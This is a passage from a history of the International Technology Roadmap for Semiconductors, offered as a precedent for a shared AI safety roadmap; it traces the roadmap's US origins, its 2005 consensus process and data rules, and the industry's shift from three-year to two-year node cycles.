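# The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors as a Precedent for a Shared AI Safety Roadmap

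## How rival chipmakers came to share a timetable, 1987 to 1998

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a public document in which the chip industries of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan set out what their manufacturing technology would have to achieve over the next 15 years. Competing companies wrote it together. The developers of the most capable AI models, by contrast, publish separate safety plans, each with its own tests and its own triggers for stronger safeguards. How the chip roadmap came about, how it worked and why it ended all bear on whether AI developers could write a joint plan and what that plan could borrow. The roadmap's history starts in the United States in 1987, when the country's chip industry thought it was losing.

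### Chips, nodes and Moore's law

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries a very large number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits. In the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Robert Doering, a Texas Instruments engineer and a US delegate to the roadmap's committee, described how a transistor works. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, opens a path for current between two others, the source and the drain. Without that voltage, ideally, no current flows.

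Factories make chips in batches on a round wafer of silicon, one layer at a time. They lay down a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive material called resist. Then, in a step called lithography, they shine light onto the resist through a mask that carries the layer's pattern. Developing the resist uncovers parts of the film, etching removes those parts, and the cycle starts again with the next layer. The upper layers form the metal wires that connect the transistors. Along the way, factories use instruments to measure line widths, film thickness and the alignment between layers, which the industry calls metrology. Finally, they cut up the wafer and package the chips that pass their tests.

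The roadmap's measure of how fine a process is was the half-pitch. Picture a row of parallel metal lines on a chip. The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so it takes in one line and one gap, and the half-pitch is half of that. A technology node was a generation of manufacturing. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) explains that the industry identified each new node by a shrink of the half-pitch, in memory chips, to 0.7 times its previous value. The factor has a simple reason behind it. If everything on the chip becomes 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide, it takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the area, and about twice as much circuitry fits on the same silicon. (Node names later parted company with any length that one could measure on a chip.)

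Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, traces it to a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. Moore saw a doubling every year and expected that to last at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. The early roadmaps used a pace between the two, with the bits of memory per chip quadrupling every three years, or doubling every 18 months. A 0.7 shrink only doubles the number of bits, so the rest of the fourfold gain had to come from larger chips and more compact memory cells.

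The trend continued because companies paid for it, not because of a law of nature. They did so because it made their products cheaper. Processing a square centimetre of silicon costs roughly the same from one generation to the next, so when more components fit on it, each one costs less. The ITRS puts the historical fall in the cost of a given function at about 25 to 29 percent a year. Very few industries have seen costs fall like this, and the chipmakers' customers had come to count on it.

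A chipmaker depends on many other companies. One makes the exposure tool that projects the pattern, another makes the resist, and others supply the masks, wafers and measuring instruments. A new generation of chips needs all of these at the same time. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) made this point about whatever technology would replace ordinary optical lithography. A new exposure tool would need suitable resists and masks, along with machines to write, inspect and repair the masks. A resist maker that finishes two years before the exposure tool is ready has spent money on something nobody can use yet, and a chipmaker whose measuring instruments arrive two years late has an idle factory. Every supplier therefore needs to know the date the others are working towards, and none can set it alone.

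### Losing ground to Japan

In the late 1970s the Japanese government and Japanese chip companies ran a series of joint research projects. The economist Kenneth Flamm writes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) that most observers thought these projects greatly improved Japan's chip manufacturing. By the mid-1980s, Kyu notes, Japan had overtaken the United States in share of the chip market. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) write that the American decline suggested to many that the country's dominance of science-based industry in general might be ending. Many people saw the competition in Cold War terms, although there was little evidence that foreign competitors meant to wipe out the American industry.

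The fear, exaggerated or not, led to government funding. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that American chipmakers were falling behind fast and called this a national security issue. The industry proposed a research consortium, SEMATECH (for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). Congress had not yet decided whether the government would join when the Congressional Budget Office published *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987) that September, but the government did join, and the Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's budget of $200 million a year. Only US companies could be members, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away NEC, a Japanese firm with a factory in the United States.

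About 20 people from SEMATECH's future member companies began planning the consortium before it had a building, running workshops from June 1987 to March 1988 to decide what it should do. At an opening meeting in Monterey, California, participants compared American manufacturing with its competitors and picked topics for about 30 detailed workshops, from lithography and etching to robotics and packaging. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, call the results the first semiconductor technology roadmaps. William Spencer ran SEMATECH from the early 1990s, and Thomas Seidel was its chief technical officer.

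Participants in the lithography workshop faced a tight schedule because new exposure tools took so long to develop. The industry had to choose quickly if it wanted to produce features of 0.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) by 1993. The group listed its options, including X-rays, and worked out what masks, resists and measurements each would need. It did not foresee that chipmakers would reach 0.35 micrometres by extending an existing ultraviolet technique, which they decided to do only in 1994. Later roadmaps used the same method, and their predictions about which technology would win were also often wrong.

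### MicroTech 2000

Congress had meanwhile set up a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988 to devise a national strategy. In April 1991, its technology committee and the White House's science office brought nearly 100 people from chipmakers, equipment and materials suppliers, universities and government to a workshop in North Carolina called MicroTech 2000. They considered whether American industry could develop a 0.12-micrometre process sooner than forecast and use it by 2000 to make a one-gigabit chip of static memory, a fast type that processors use.

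The workshop's August 1991 report laid out a path that would put the industry about one generation ahead of schedule. Spencer and Seidel recall that chipmakers generally believed the technology could move that fast but doubted whether it was worth the money.

This left the government with several competing requests. Owen Williams of Motorola, who chaired the later roadmap committee, told a trade journalist that three groups each had a programme (Nesdore, in *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*). They were the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which the industry had founded in 1982 to pay for university research, SEMATECH and, most recently, the advisory committee. Each went to Washington and presented its own programme as the one that would save the industry. "We needed to speak with one voice," Williams said.

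Shortly before it closed, the advisory committee asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' trade body, to take over the MicroTech report. SIA formed a technology committee under Gordon Moore, by then chairman of Intel. This committee began drawing up a new plan instead of carrying out the MicroTech one.

### The 1992 roadmap

Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, reconstructed the preparations from interviews with four people who worked on them. A steering committee of 20 senior people from industry and government started about six months ahead and met every three to four weeks. It chose 11 technical areas and appointed the heads of a working group for each. Those heads drafted a roadmap for their area and sent it out in a briefing paper of about 25 pages, two weeks before the other participants arrived. Moore signed the invitations himself.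 The committee checked every guest list to make sure that suppliers, universities and government were all represented and that no single company dominated a group. It did not let invitees send substitutes.

About 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. (Spencer and Seidel, who took part, date MicroTech 2000 to April 1991 and the first official roadmap to November 1992. Flamm gives 1992 and 1994.) The working groups covered lithography, chip design and testing, the wiring between transistors, packaging, factory systems and other areas, with environment, safety and health added late. The groups alternated between separate and joint sessions to reach agreement, then debated the unresolved issues openly in front of everyone. The manufacturing systems group split into three camps at one point and needed two facilitators.

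The groups could not recommend new organisations, and they had to assume that the industry would not invest significantly more than it already did. These limits probably did a lot to make agreement possible, because they left much less to fight over. Looking back, Doering called the first edition a "pretty rushed job" compared with later practice, and said it was partly a reply to a government request for a list of the industry's most urgent research needs.

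MicroTech 2000 had fixed on one generation of technology. The 1992 roadmap described the industry's position that year and then the needs of five generations, spaced three years apart, out to 2007. A single table of overall characteristics held it together, and all the working groups started from it. These are some of its columns, with DRAM standing for dynamic random-access memory, the ordinary working memory of a computer:

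| Year | Feature size (micrometres) | Logic gates per chip | DRAM bits per chip | DRAM chip area (mm²) | Wafer processing cost ($ per cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 300,000 | 16 million | 132 | 4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 800,000 | 64 million | 200 | 3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 2 million | 256 million | 320 | 3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 5 million | 1 billion | 500 | 3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 10 million | 4 billion | 700 | 3.60 |
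| 2007 | 0.10 | 20 million | 16 billion | 1,000 | 3.50 |

Each row is a generation, and the year is roughly when production starts. Feature size shrinks to about 0.7 times its previous value at most steps, and memory quadruples at every step. A logic gate here is a small group of transistors, typically four, that performs one logical operation, not the gate terminal of a single transistor.

The last two columns show that the table was less a forecast than a calculation of what the silicon would have to look like for the historical fall in cost to continue. In 1992 a memory chip of 1.32 square centimetres, at $4.00 per square centimetre, cost $5.28 to process, or about 33 cents per million bits. In 2007 a chip of 10 square centimetres at $3.50 would cost $35 but hold a thousand times as much, bringing the cost to about a fifth of a cent per million bits. Leaving aside faulty chips, packaging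 and testing, that is a fall of between 28 and 29 percent a year, within the 25 to 30 percent that Spencer and Seidel give as the industry's long-run record.

The groups then allotted 35 percent of the processing cost to lithography, 25 percent to metal layers and etching, 20 percent to cleaning, 15 percent to furnaces and implants, and 5 percent to metrology. For the 1998 generation, lithography's share was about $1.33 per square centimetre. A company designing an exposure tool now had a target date, feature size and cost. Spencer and Seidel write that no earlier industry roadmap had treated production cost as a key measure.

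The full table also puts the one-gigabit static memory chip, at 0.12 micrometres, in 2004, four years later than MicroTech 2000 had wanted it. When the industry wrote its own timetable, it went back to its usual pace, though that pace quickened later in the decade.

### The 1994 edition

SIA published the results in two volumes in 1993 and distributed them free worldwide. It repeated the exercise in 1994 under the title *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (NTRS), a name that later accounts also use for the 1992 edition. The 11 working groups had been merged into eight, and one coordinating group had replaced three committees. Almost 300 people attended the workshop in Boulder, Colorado, which lasted only one day because the groups had settled most questions beforehand. The new table ran to 2010, when features were expected to measure 0.07 micrometres. It also set the size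 of future wafers at 300 millimetres, starting with the 0.18-micrometre generation. The 1992 edition had left the size open, with a range of 200 to 400 millimetres.

The 1994 edition assumed that memory would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts did not believe this, but they could not agree on how much slower progress would be or how to work it out, so the committee kept the old rate. Moore's law made a good basis for a joint plan partly because everybody already knew the existing rate, while choosing a slower one would have meant arguing over whose pessimistic forecast was right.

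### What each party gained

The roadmap gave suppliers a date and a specification, and Williams told Nesdore that toolmakers could now build equipment with high confidence that the industry would want it. Researchers on longer projects also benefited, because they could see what a technology would have to do in 10 or 15 years. Before the roadmap, they had been guessing, and often did not know that their technology would fall short of what chipmakers needed. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) also identifies equipment and materials companies as the ones whose research the roadmap guided.

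Chipmakers gained by sharing the cost of research. The 1997 NTRS reports that individual companies spent the most, and spent it on the generation they were about to manufacture. Joint programmes, universities and federal agencies worked mainly on later generations, for which few or no solutions were known. This later-generation work is precompetitive research, which comes early enough that rivals can share the results and still compete on the products. Kyu quotes an example from the 1994 edition. Several lithography methods with different light sources were in contention, but researchers could develop one common stage, the part of the exposure tool that holds and moves the wafer, for all of them.

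The government got a single list of priorities instead of three rival appeals, and by 1995, according to Spencer and Seidel, it was using the roadmap to help decide which chip research to fund. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and organised its programmes to match. For example, the 1992 groups concluded that the industry was spending too little on design, design software, testing and packaging compared with factory processes, which helped persuade SEMATECH's board to start work in those areas in 1993. The roadmap cost about $1 million a year, roughly 0.5% of SEMATECH's original budget.

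Most of this testimony comes from people who ran the roadmap and had reason to think well of it. Kyu, an outsider, remarks that its effect on the industry had not been well studied. The organisers were frank about some of the drawbacks, though. Williams complained that funding agencies treated the potential solutions in the document as the only ones worth pursuing and refused to fund anything else. Other readers assumed the roadmap already contained the answers and asked why new research was necessary. It was meant as a list of needs, and the 1997 edition relied more on numbers partly to stop readers mistaking it for a list of solutions.

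### The invitation of April 1998

By then a national roadmap no longer suited the industry. Chipmakers had opened factories around the world during the 1990s, and their suppliers had followed. Paolo Gargini of Intel gives this as the reason for making the roadmap international, because a guide for the whole industry needed contributions from every region that led in some part of it (Gargini, in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*). American firms also had a practical interest, since in some areas the best equipment and materials came from abroad. Flamm writes that the recovery of the US industry was critical to political support for opening up SEMATECH. The consortium let foreign companies into some of its projects from 1995 and stopped taking federal money in 1996.

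In April 1998, at a meeting of the World Semiconductor Council, SIA invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to write the roadmap with it. The trade associations of all four regions accepted, although SEMATECH had refused the Japanese company NEC ten years earlier. According to Doering, foreign companies attended in 1998 as observers and critics before they became full participants. The five associations first updated the 1997 American tables, then published their first complete joint edition in 1999.

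## How the consensus process worked: the 2005 edition

After the first joint edition in 1999, the five associations published a full revision every two years. For the 2005 edition, they drew on 1,288 experts, 27 percent more than in 2003. The roadmap was not binding. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005) describes the roadmap committee's procedure. Slides and articles by Japanese participants describe steps that it omits, most importantly how companies' confidential plans became published numbers.

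### The committee and the working groups

The five regions sent 14 people to the International Roadmap Committee in 2005: four from Europe, three each from Taiwan and the United States, and two each from Japan and Korea. The members guided the working groups, hosted the workshops and edited the final text.

Fifteen working groups wrote the 2005 edition. Eleven covered the making of a chip, from the products it would go into and its design, through transistors, lithography and wiring, to running the factory and packaging the finished chip. One of these 11 covered devices beyond existing transistors that were still in the laboratory. The other four groups covered matters that arose at every stage: measurement, computer modelling, yield (the share of chips that work), and environment, safety and health.

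| Region | Participants | Affiliation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 709 (55%) | Chipmakers | 677 (53%) |
| Japan | 223 (17%) | Consortia, research institutes and universities | 274 (21%) |
| Taiwan | 172 (13%) | Equipment and materials suppliers | 263 (20%) |
| Europe | 124 (10%) | Others | 74 (6%) |
| Korea | 60 (5%) | | |

The mix varied from group to group. Researchers made up a larger share of the group on future devices, while suppliers were more common in lithography and wiring, where the work affected equipment for the next few years. Americans made up more than half of the experts but only three of the 14 committee members. These figures count people, so they do not show which companies did most of the work.

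Full editions came out in odd years, and in even years the groups corrected only the tables. In 2005 the groups met three times, in Munich, San Francisco and Seoul. They usually met in Europe in April, in San Francisco in July alongside a large trade show, and in Japan, Korea or Taiwan in December, according to *ITRS 2012年改訂版の概要* (石内, 2013) by Hidemi Ishiuchi of Toshiba, who chaired the Japanese roadmap committee. The groups also held a public conference at the July and December meetings, where they presented their latest figures and asked the rest of the industry for comments.

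Much of the work happened between these meetings. Members held teleconferences, met at scientific conferences and worked out a position within their own region first. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (2013) described the international workshops as mostly an exchange of "already digested recommendations". An outsider at a public conference therefore saw positions that experts had already negotiated at least once.

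### From first draft to published table

The committee started with a table titled Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics, which listed headline figures such as half-pitch, chip size, supply voltage and cost for every year from 2005 to 2020. The method went back to 1992, when the working groups had also started from a single table. Spencer and Seidel recall that each group then wrote a draft, or "strawman", and revised it with its own members.

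In 2005, too, each working group drew up its own, more detailed tables for the same years. Alan Allan, an Intel engineer who worked on the overall table, explains in *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap* that a group could name one row of the overall table as the driver for any row in its own tables. For instance, the length of a transistor's gate might drive the row for how precisely a factory must control that length. If the committee later moved the driver row a year earlier, every row tied to it moved earlier too, by default. A group that thought the new date impossible had to object and argue for more time.

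The groups also had to agree with each other, and they used the overall table to find contradictions between chapters. Gate length, for example, involved both lithography and etching. A shorter gate makes a faster transistor, and factories could print a line and then etch away its sides to make a gate shorter than lithography alone could print. For processors in 2005, the roadmap specified a finished gate length of 32 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The lithography and etching groups agreed that the printed line should be 1.6818 times as long, or 54 nanometres. A smaller factor would have made lithography harder and etching easier.

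Changing one date could cause problems elsewhere in the roadmap. Earlier editions had projected a new insulating material under the gate from 2007. The 2005 edition delayed this to 2008, the same year metal gates were due. In *ITRS 2005 Edition（国際半導体技術ロードマップ2005年版）の概要* (2006), published in JEITA Review, the magazine of Japan's electronics industry association, Ishiuchi pointed out that two important changes would now arrive together. The committee and the groups settled the final contents in Seoul on 12 and 13 December 2005, presented them at a press conference and put the full text of more than 800 pages on the web.

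Allan writes that the overall table also provided a "top-down business incentive" to balance the groups' tendency to become conservative. An expert who promised a new resist for 2009 and delivered it in 2011 would hold up everyone else, while one who asked for 2011 at the start would lose very little. Because a new generation of chips needs all its parts at the same time, the most cautious of the 15 groups could have set the date for the rest. The committee therefore based its headline dates partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical rate of progress, and asked the groups what that would take.

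The 2004 update had given a range of 2011 to 2015 for the introduction of the 450-millimetre wafer. The 2005 edition named 2012, a year that came from an economic model. The committee explained that the date was meant less as a forecast than as a way to get the working groups to start on the technical problems.

The numbers in the 2005 ITRS are hard to interpret. Within a few pages, the roadmap says that it predicts the industry's main trends, that it presents the "best current estimate" of research needs, and that it is "not so much a forecasting exercise". The table does not show which of these descriptions applies to a given date.

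### How private plans became a public number

Chipmakers closely guard the schedule for their next process, but a joint timetable is of little use if it ignores their plans. The roadmap's solution is easiest to see for memory chips, in slides that Toshihiro Sugii of Fujitsu, leader of the Japanese working group on devices, presented in March 2006.

Sugii (杉井, 2006), in *2005年版ロードマップの背景と内容* ("Background and contents of the 2005 roadmap"), reports that the large DRAM makers in Japan, the United States, Korea and Europe received a 17-item questionnaire. It asked for the half-pitch, memory cell size, chip capacity and area, how long a cell holds its charge, and several details of the capacitor that stores the charge. The slides plot the answers as curves for up to four companies, labelled A to D, next to the old and new roadmaps. The group then produced the 2005 figures from the answers using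 what Sugii calls the "second-company rule".

The slides do not spell out the rule, but it matches how the roadmap defined its dates. Each year in the tables was a year of production. Production began when a manufacturing site, using production equipment, first shipped more than 10,000 chips a month, provided that a second company followed within three months. Customers also had to have approved the product, which could take up to a year after they received samples. Ishiuchi's simpler definition in the JEITA Review is the year in which the first two companies had both passed 10,000 chips a month.

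The two versions give different results when the second company is late. If it follows nine months after the first, the official wording gives no date for the first company's start, while Ishiuchi's gives the date of the second. The second-company rule most likely followed Ishiuchi's reading. If four memory makers planned to reach 65 nanometres in 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2009, the roadmap would print 2007.

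This was a neat way to publish useful information without exposing any company, but it hid a good deal. In the example, a reader cannot tell that one company is a year ahead, or which company it is. Nor can a reader tell when the two slower companies plan to arrive, because the published date would still be 2007 even if they planned to arrive in 2015.

The rule also didn't indicate large-scale production, because 10,000 chips is very few. In the committee's example, a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month, with 430 chips on each wafer and 70 percent of them working, makes about 6 million good chips a month. It would need only 33 wafers to make 10,000 good chips, less than a fifth of one percent of its monthly output. The committee estimated that the climb to full capacity took another nine to twelve months, so a supplier that read "2007" as the year of large orders would have been too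 early.

Small changes in the definition could move a date by a year. The 2001 edition dated 130-nanometre memory to 2001. In 2003, DRAM makers supplied their dates under the stricter test of customer approval, and the date moved to 2002.

The questionnaire left the half-pitch figures as they were in the 2004 tables but led to more cautious values for some less prominent numbers. The area of a memory cell is *a* × *F*², where *F* is the half-pitch and *a* depends on the design of the cell. In the old roadmap, *a* was 7.5 in 2005 and 7 in the following two years. The new one kept it at 8 until 2007. At a half-pitch of 80 nanometres, this raised the area of a cell in 2005 from 0.048 to 0.051 square micrometres. The new roadmap also moved the four-gigabit chip from 2008 to 2009 and the 32-gigabit chip from 2016 to 2018.

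For flash memory, which keeps its data without power, the group followed the market. The 2004 tables had a half-pitch of 80 nanometres for 2005 and 70 for 2006. Two companies then started making flash chips at about 73 nanometres in 2005, nearly a year early, so the group changed the figures to 76 for 2005 and 64 for 2006. It kept using both kinds of evidence. STRJ's *WG6 PIDS (Process、 Integration、 Device、 and Structures)* (2009), a report by the same Japanese group, bases its revised memory figures on interviews with companies and on product information.

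The idea of two companies reaching production almost together did not last. In slides from March 2013, Ishiuchi listed a proposal to date production from the first company alone, probably because even fast followers might trail the leader by one to three years, according to a note on the schedule for new transistors.

### One row, cell by cell

In the 2005 edition, the half-pitch of DRAM headed every working group's tables, although the edition stopped calling it the technology node. One formula generates nearly all of the row's 16 values. The committee assumed that the half-pitch would halve every six years, which means multiplying it by 0.5^(1/6), or 0.8909, every year. It started from 90 nanometres in 2004, a figure that a survey of manufacturers had confirmed. The table compares the printed values with the formula's, all in nanometres.

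| Year | Printed | Formula | Year | Printed | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 | 80.2 | 2013 | 32 | 31.8 |
| 2006 | 70 | 71.4 | 2014 | 28 | 28.3 |
| 2007 | 65 | 63.6 | 2015 | 25 | 25.3 |
| 2008 | 57 | 56.7 | 2016 | 22 | 22.5 |
| 2009 | 50 | 50.5 | 2017 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 2010 | 45 | 45.0 | 2018 | 18 | 17.9 |
| 2011 | 40 | 40.1 | 2019 | 16 | 15.9 |
| 2012 | 36 | 35.7 | 2020 | 14 | 14.2 |

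Every printed value is within 1.5 nanometres of the formula. The row's 16 numbers therefore follow from one measurement, the 90 nanometres of 2004, and one decision, the rate of shrinking. The competitors, spread across three continents, had to agree only on that rate, which the manufacturers' answers had already suggested.

How to print such lines was a harder question, and the cells for it differ a lot. For 65 nanometres, due in 2007, the lithography group expected to use existing equipment with light of 193 nanometres, with or without water between the lens and the wafer. For 45 nanometres, due in 2010, the version with water was listed first, with other liquids and extreme ultraviolet light as alternatives. Extreme ultraviolet light, which no factory yet used, was listed first for 32 and 22 nanometres. For 16 nanometres, due in 2019, the first entry was "innovative technology".

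### The red brick wall

The working groups colour-coded their tables to show these differences. A white cell meant that a manufacturable solution existed and engineers were already optimising it. Yellow meant that they knew of a solution that still needed development but trusted it to be ready in time. A third marking, for interim solutions, meant that production could start on schedule with a workaround, but yield or process control would have to improve later. Red meant that nobody knew of a manufacturable solution, and people in the industry called the red area the "red brick wall".

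By these definitions, the lithography group's position matched white and yellow at 65 nanometres but was much closer to red at 16 nanometres.

The committee explained that red covered two different opinions. In some cases the experts believed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any method proposed so far. In others they believed that the industry would never reach it, because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. A research manager could not tell from the colour alone which opinion applied, but would want to know, because in the first case there was a problem to solve and in the second the money should probably go elsewhere.

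The committee wrote that red numbers were "only meant as warnings" and that readers should not treat them as targets. It added that readers tended to assume every number would certainly be implemented, whatever its colour, and called this "a serious mistake". The 2013 edition repeats the passage almost word for word, which suggests that the committee was still worried about this eight years later.

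The layout did little to discourage readers from taking the dates literally. Red numbers appeared in the same rows as white ones and looked just as exact, and a formula like the one for half-pitch gave a value for 2020 as easily as for 2006. Taking the dates literally could also be expensive. In the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004), the record of a panel discussion, the economist David Mowery said that equipment makers had relied on the roadmap's timing for a new wafer size and had paid to develop tools too early. He did not blame the roadmap, since no roadmap can remove uncertainty.

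### How much agreement there was

The committee called its method consensus building. Neither its 2005 nor its 2013 account of the procedure mentions a vote or a veto. The 2013 edition describes the committee as "entirely responsible" for all decisions. NIST's *PML Leadership Prominent Throughout Newly Released ITRS* (2014), an article from the US government's measurement institute, instead places the agreement in the working groups below the committee, whose chairs led meetings, kept in touch with members between meetings and sought help from other experts.

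These two accounts are compatible. The committee controlled the framework and made the final decisions, but it depended on the groups for judgements that only specialists could make. For example, when flash memory needed its own row, the lithography group decided how far ahead of DRAM flash could run on the same equipment. In both accounts, no single company had a formal right to block a figure, but a large memory maker could influence the result through its answers to the questionnaire.

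The regions were not quite equal partners. George Scalise of SIA told the same panel that the founders had considered a structure like the United Nations', with a new leader and new forms of governance every year. They decided this would be inefficient and that SIA should keep leading. Scalise said SIA's continued leadership met resistance at first, but SIA's side prevailed.

The 2005 edition had a good way of recording open disagreement between companies about technology. The group printed "parallel paths", with overlapping dates and separate rows for each transistor design. The 2004 tables had assumed that makers of fast processors would all change designs in step, using ordinary flat transistors until 2007, then transistors in a very thin film of silicon on an insulator, and from 2010 transistors with two gates. By 2005 it was clear that some companies would stay with the flat design for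 as long as they could while others would leave it early.

The rows also showed how much current each design was expected to leak when switched off. For 2012, Sugii reports, the projections were 0.34 microamperes per micrometre of width for the flat transistor, 0.29 for the thin-film design and 0.11 for the design with two gates. A company could stay with the older flat transistor, but its chips would waste more power. Separate rows were more informative than an average or a compromise date would have been, though they did not name the companies on each side.

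It is harder to establish whether big firms ran the process. In *リソグラフィとＩＴＲＳ* ("Lithography and the ITRS"), Masaomi Kameyama (龜山) notes that people sometimes called the ITRS the "Intel roadmap" and questioned its value because they thought it favoured particular companies. Kameyama worked for Nikon, which made exposure tools, and belonged to the lithography group in 2005, so this is an insider's view from the suppliers' side. Kameyama argues that, with few chipmakers left, a shared roadmap suited the leading companies because it protected them from technical surprises and lowered their research costs, which could be true even if nobody rigged the numbers.

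The second-company rule fits this argument. It stopped any single firm from setting the date for memory chips, but on the most likely reading it gave no weight to the plans of the third or fourth company. The 2013 edition offers some contrary evidence, since three NIST scientists chaired or co-chaired working groups for it. But those groups covered measurement, tiny mechanical devices and radio chips, which were some distance from the rows that set the industry's pace. The available record supports the nickname less well than it supports Kameyama's claim about who benefited.

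Mowery also worried that consensus may suppress less orthodox alternatives. The committee knew of this danger, so it printed only examples of potential solutions, warned that the lists were incomplete and denied that a listing was an endorsement. However, funding agencies had already treated such lists as closed in the 1990s, and a disclaimer does little to prevent this.

### Costs and compliance

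In the mid-1990s, Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the roadmap at about $1 million a year. They called roadmaps expensive and time-consuming, and compared this with the roughly $750,000 that a national survey of physics had cost in 1986. Almost 300 people attended the 1994 workshop, so $1 million comes to little more than $3,000 each. That would not have paid for much of a senior engineer's time, so the participants' employers presumably paid most of the real cost. The 2005 edition involved more than four times as many people as the 1994 workshop.

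Support could also shrink. Five chip companies sponsored Japan's national committee: Fujitsu Semiconductor, Renesas, Rohm, Sony and Toshiba. Ishiuchi reports that after a budget cut, the committee suspended its groups on factories, on modelling, and on environment, safety and health from April 2010. The international chapters on those subjects continued with less work from Japan.

The committee stated in 2005 that taking part did not commit any company to meeting the targets, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims in commercial disputes. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) carried a shorter disclaimer on its cover, which described the roadmap as intended for "technology assessment only" and without regard to commercial considerations about individual products or equipment.

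Companies nevertheless took the roadmap seriously, mostly out of self-interest. Suppliers had to deliver trial versions of new tools and materials two to three years before the first production, so they needed a target date long before any customer placed a large order. Once suppliers were working towards the roadmap's date, a chipmaker that planned to start production much earlier risked having no equipment, or having to pay for its development alone. A chipmaker that was late risked looking behind its competitors. The 2005 ITRS reported that companies measured each other against the roadmap, and accepted that the document had to some extent become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

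These pressures discouraged companies from missing the published date more than from beating it. A firm that fell behind lost ground to its competitors, but one that could find the tools to get there early gained an advantage. Doering, who sat on the committee, told the National Research Council panel that the roadmap may have encouraged the industry to speed up simply by putting "a stake in the ground" for companies to try to pass.

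## The change from a three-year to a two-year cycle

Chipmakers outpaced the roadmap almost at once. In the second half of the 1990s, the node cycle, the time between one technology node and the next, shortened from about three years to about two. SEMATECH's 1992 strategy was to achieve this change for its members, and Flamm calls the roadmap a crucial element of that strategy. Yet the roadmap's own tables kept showing the slower pace, which leaves open whether the roadmap sped the industry up or only recorded, rather late, what companies were already doing.

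### What the tables predicted

Chipmakers had introduced a new node roughly every three years since the 1970s, and the working groups for the 1994 edition assumed this pace would continue. On that schedule the 250-nanometre node was due in 1998, but it arrived in 1997. Flamm writes that the 1997 edition then kept to two-year steps for the 180-nanometre node and those after it.

The roadmap committee's own account is more complicated. According to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, its 2000 update of the headline tables, people working on the roadmap noticed during 1998 and 1999 that the industry was at least a year ahead of the 1997 edition. They discussed whether the cycle might be shortening to two years, and expected the 130-nanometre node in 2001. But the edition they finished in November 1999 still had three-year steps, with 130 nanometres in 2002. In 2000 they moved that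 node to 2001.

The committee considered three scenarios for the years after 2001. In the slowest, the industry would take four years to get from 130 to 100 nanometres, and in the next, three. In the fastest, which the committee called "most aggressive" and used for its tables, the industry would reach 90 nanometres in 2004. A new node would then follow every three years in all three scenarios.

The table gives the year in which each edition expected each node.

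| Edition | 250 nm | 180 nm | 130 nm | 100 or 90 nm | 70 or 65 nm | 50 or 45 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | – |
| 1999 | – | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 |
| 2000 update | – | 1999 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 2005 | – | – | – | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |

Between the 1994 edition and the 2000 update, the date for 130 nanometres moved three years earlier, and the dates for the next two nodes moved earlier too. But the forecasts always returned to three-year steps after the node that companies were already working on. Flamm still described this pattern in 2009. The roadmap forecast a two-year cycle for the near future and a three-year cycle after that, but the industry did not slow down when the forecast said it would.

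In 2001 the economist Dale Jorgenson asked a National Research Council panel why the roadmap had underestimated the pace. Doering, the Texas Instruments engineer on the roadmap committee, answered that the industry had adopted the two-year cycle for "purely competitive" reasons. He added that two years was about the shortest time in which the industry could complete the research for a new generation, and might not be quite long enough for every part of the technology to improve evenly. If the working groups shared this view, their forecasts make more sense as predictions that the industry could not keep working at its limit. Those predictions were reasonable but turned out to be wrong for more than a decade.

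The change was hard to date, even in hindsight. Flamm (2021) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the roadmaps first placed it in 1995 and that editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. Flamm thinks the economists Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel made a persuasive case for the mid-1990s. Dating the change is difficult partly because a node's date depends on what counts as production, so "two years" is an average over several nodes.

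### What a faster cycle is worth

Shrinking a transistor's length and width to 0.7 times their previous size roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit on the same area of silicon. If that happens every three years, density grows about 26 percent a year (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If it happens every two years, density grows about 41 percent a year (2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41). After six years, density is 4 times higher on the three-year cycle and 8 times higher on the two-year cycle. After twelve years, the multiples are 16 and 64.

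Flamm turns this into costs with a simple identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per area of working silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

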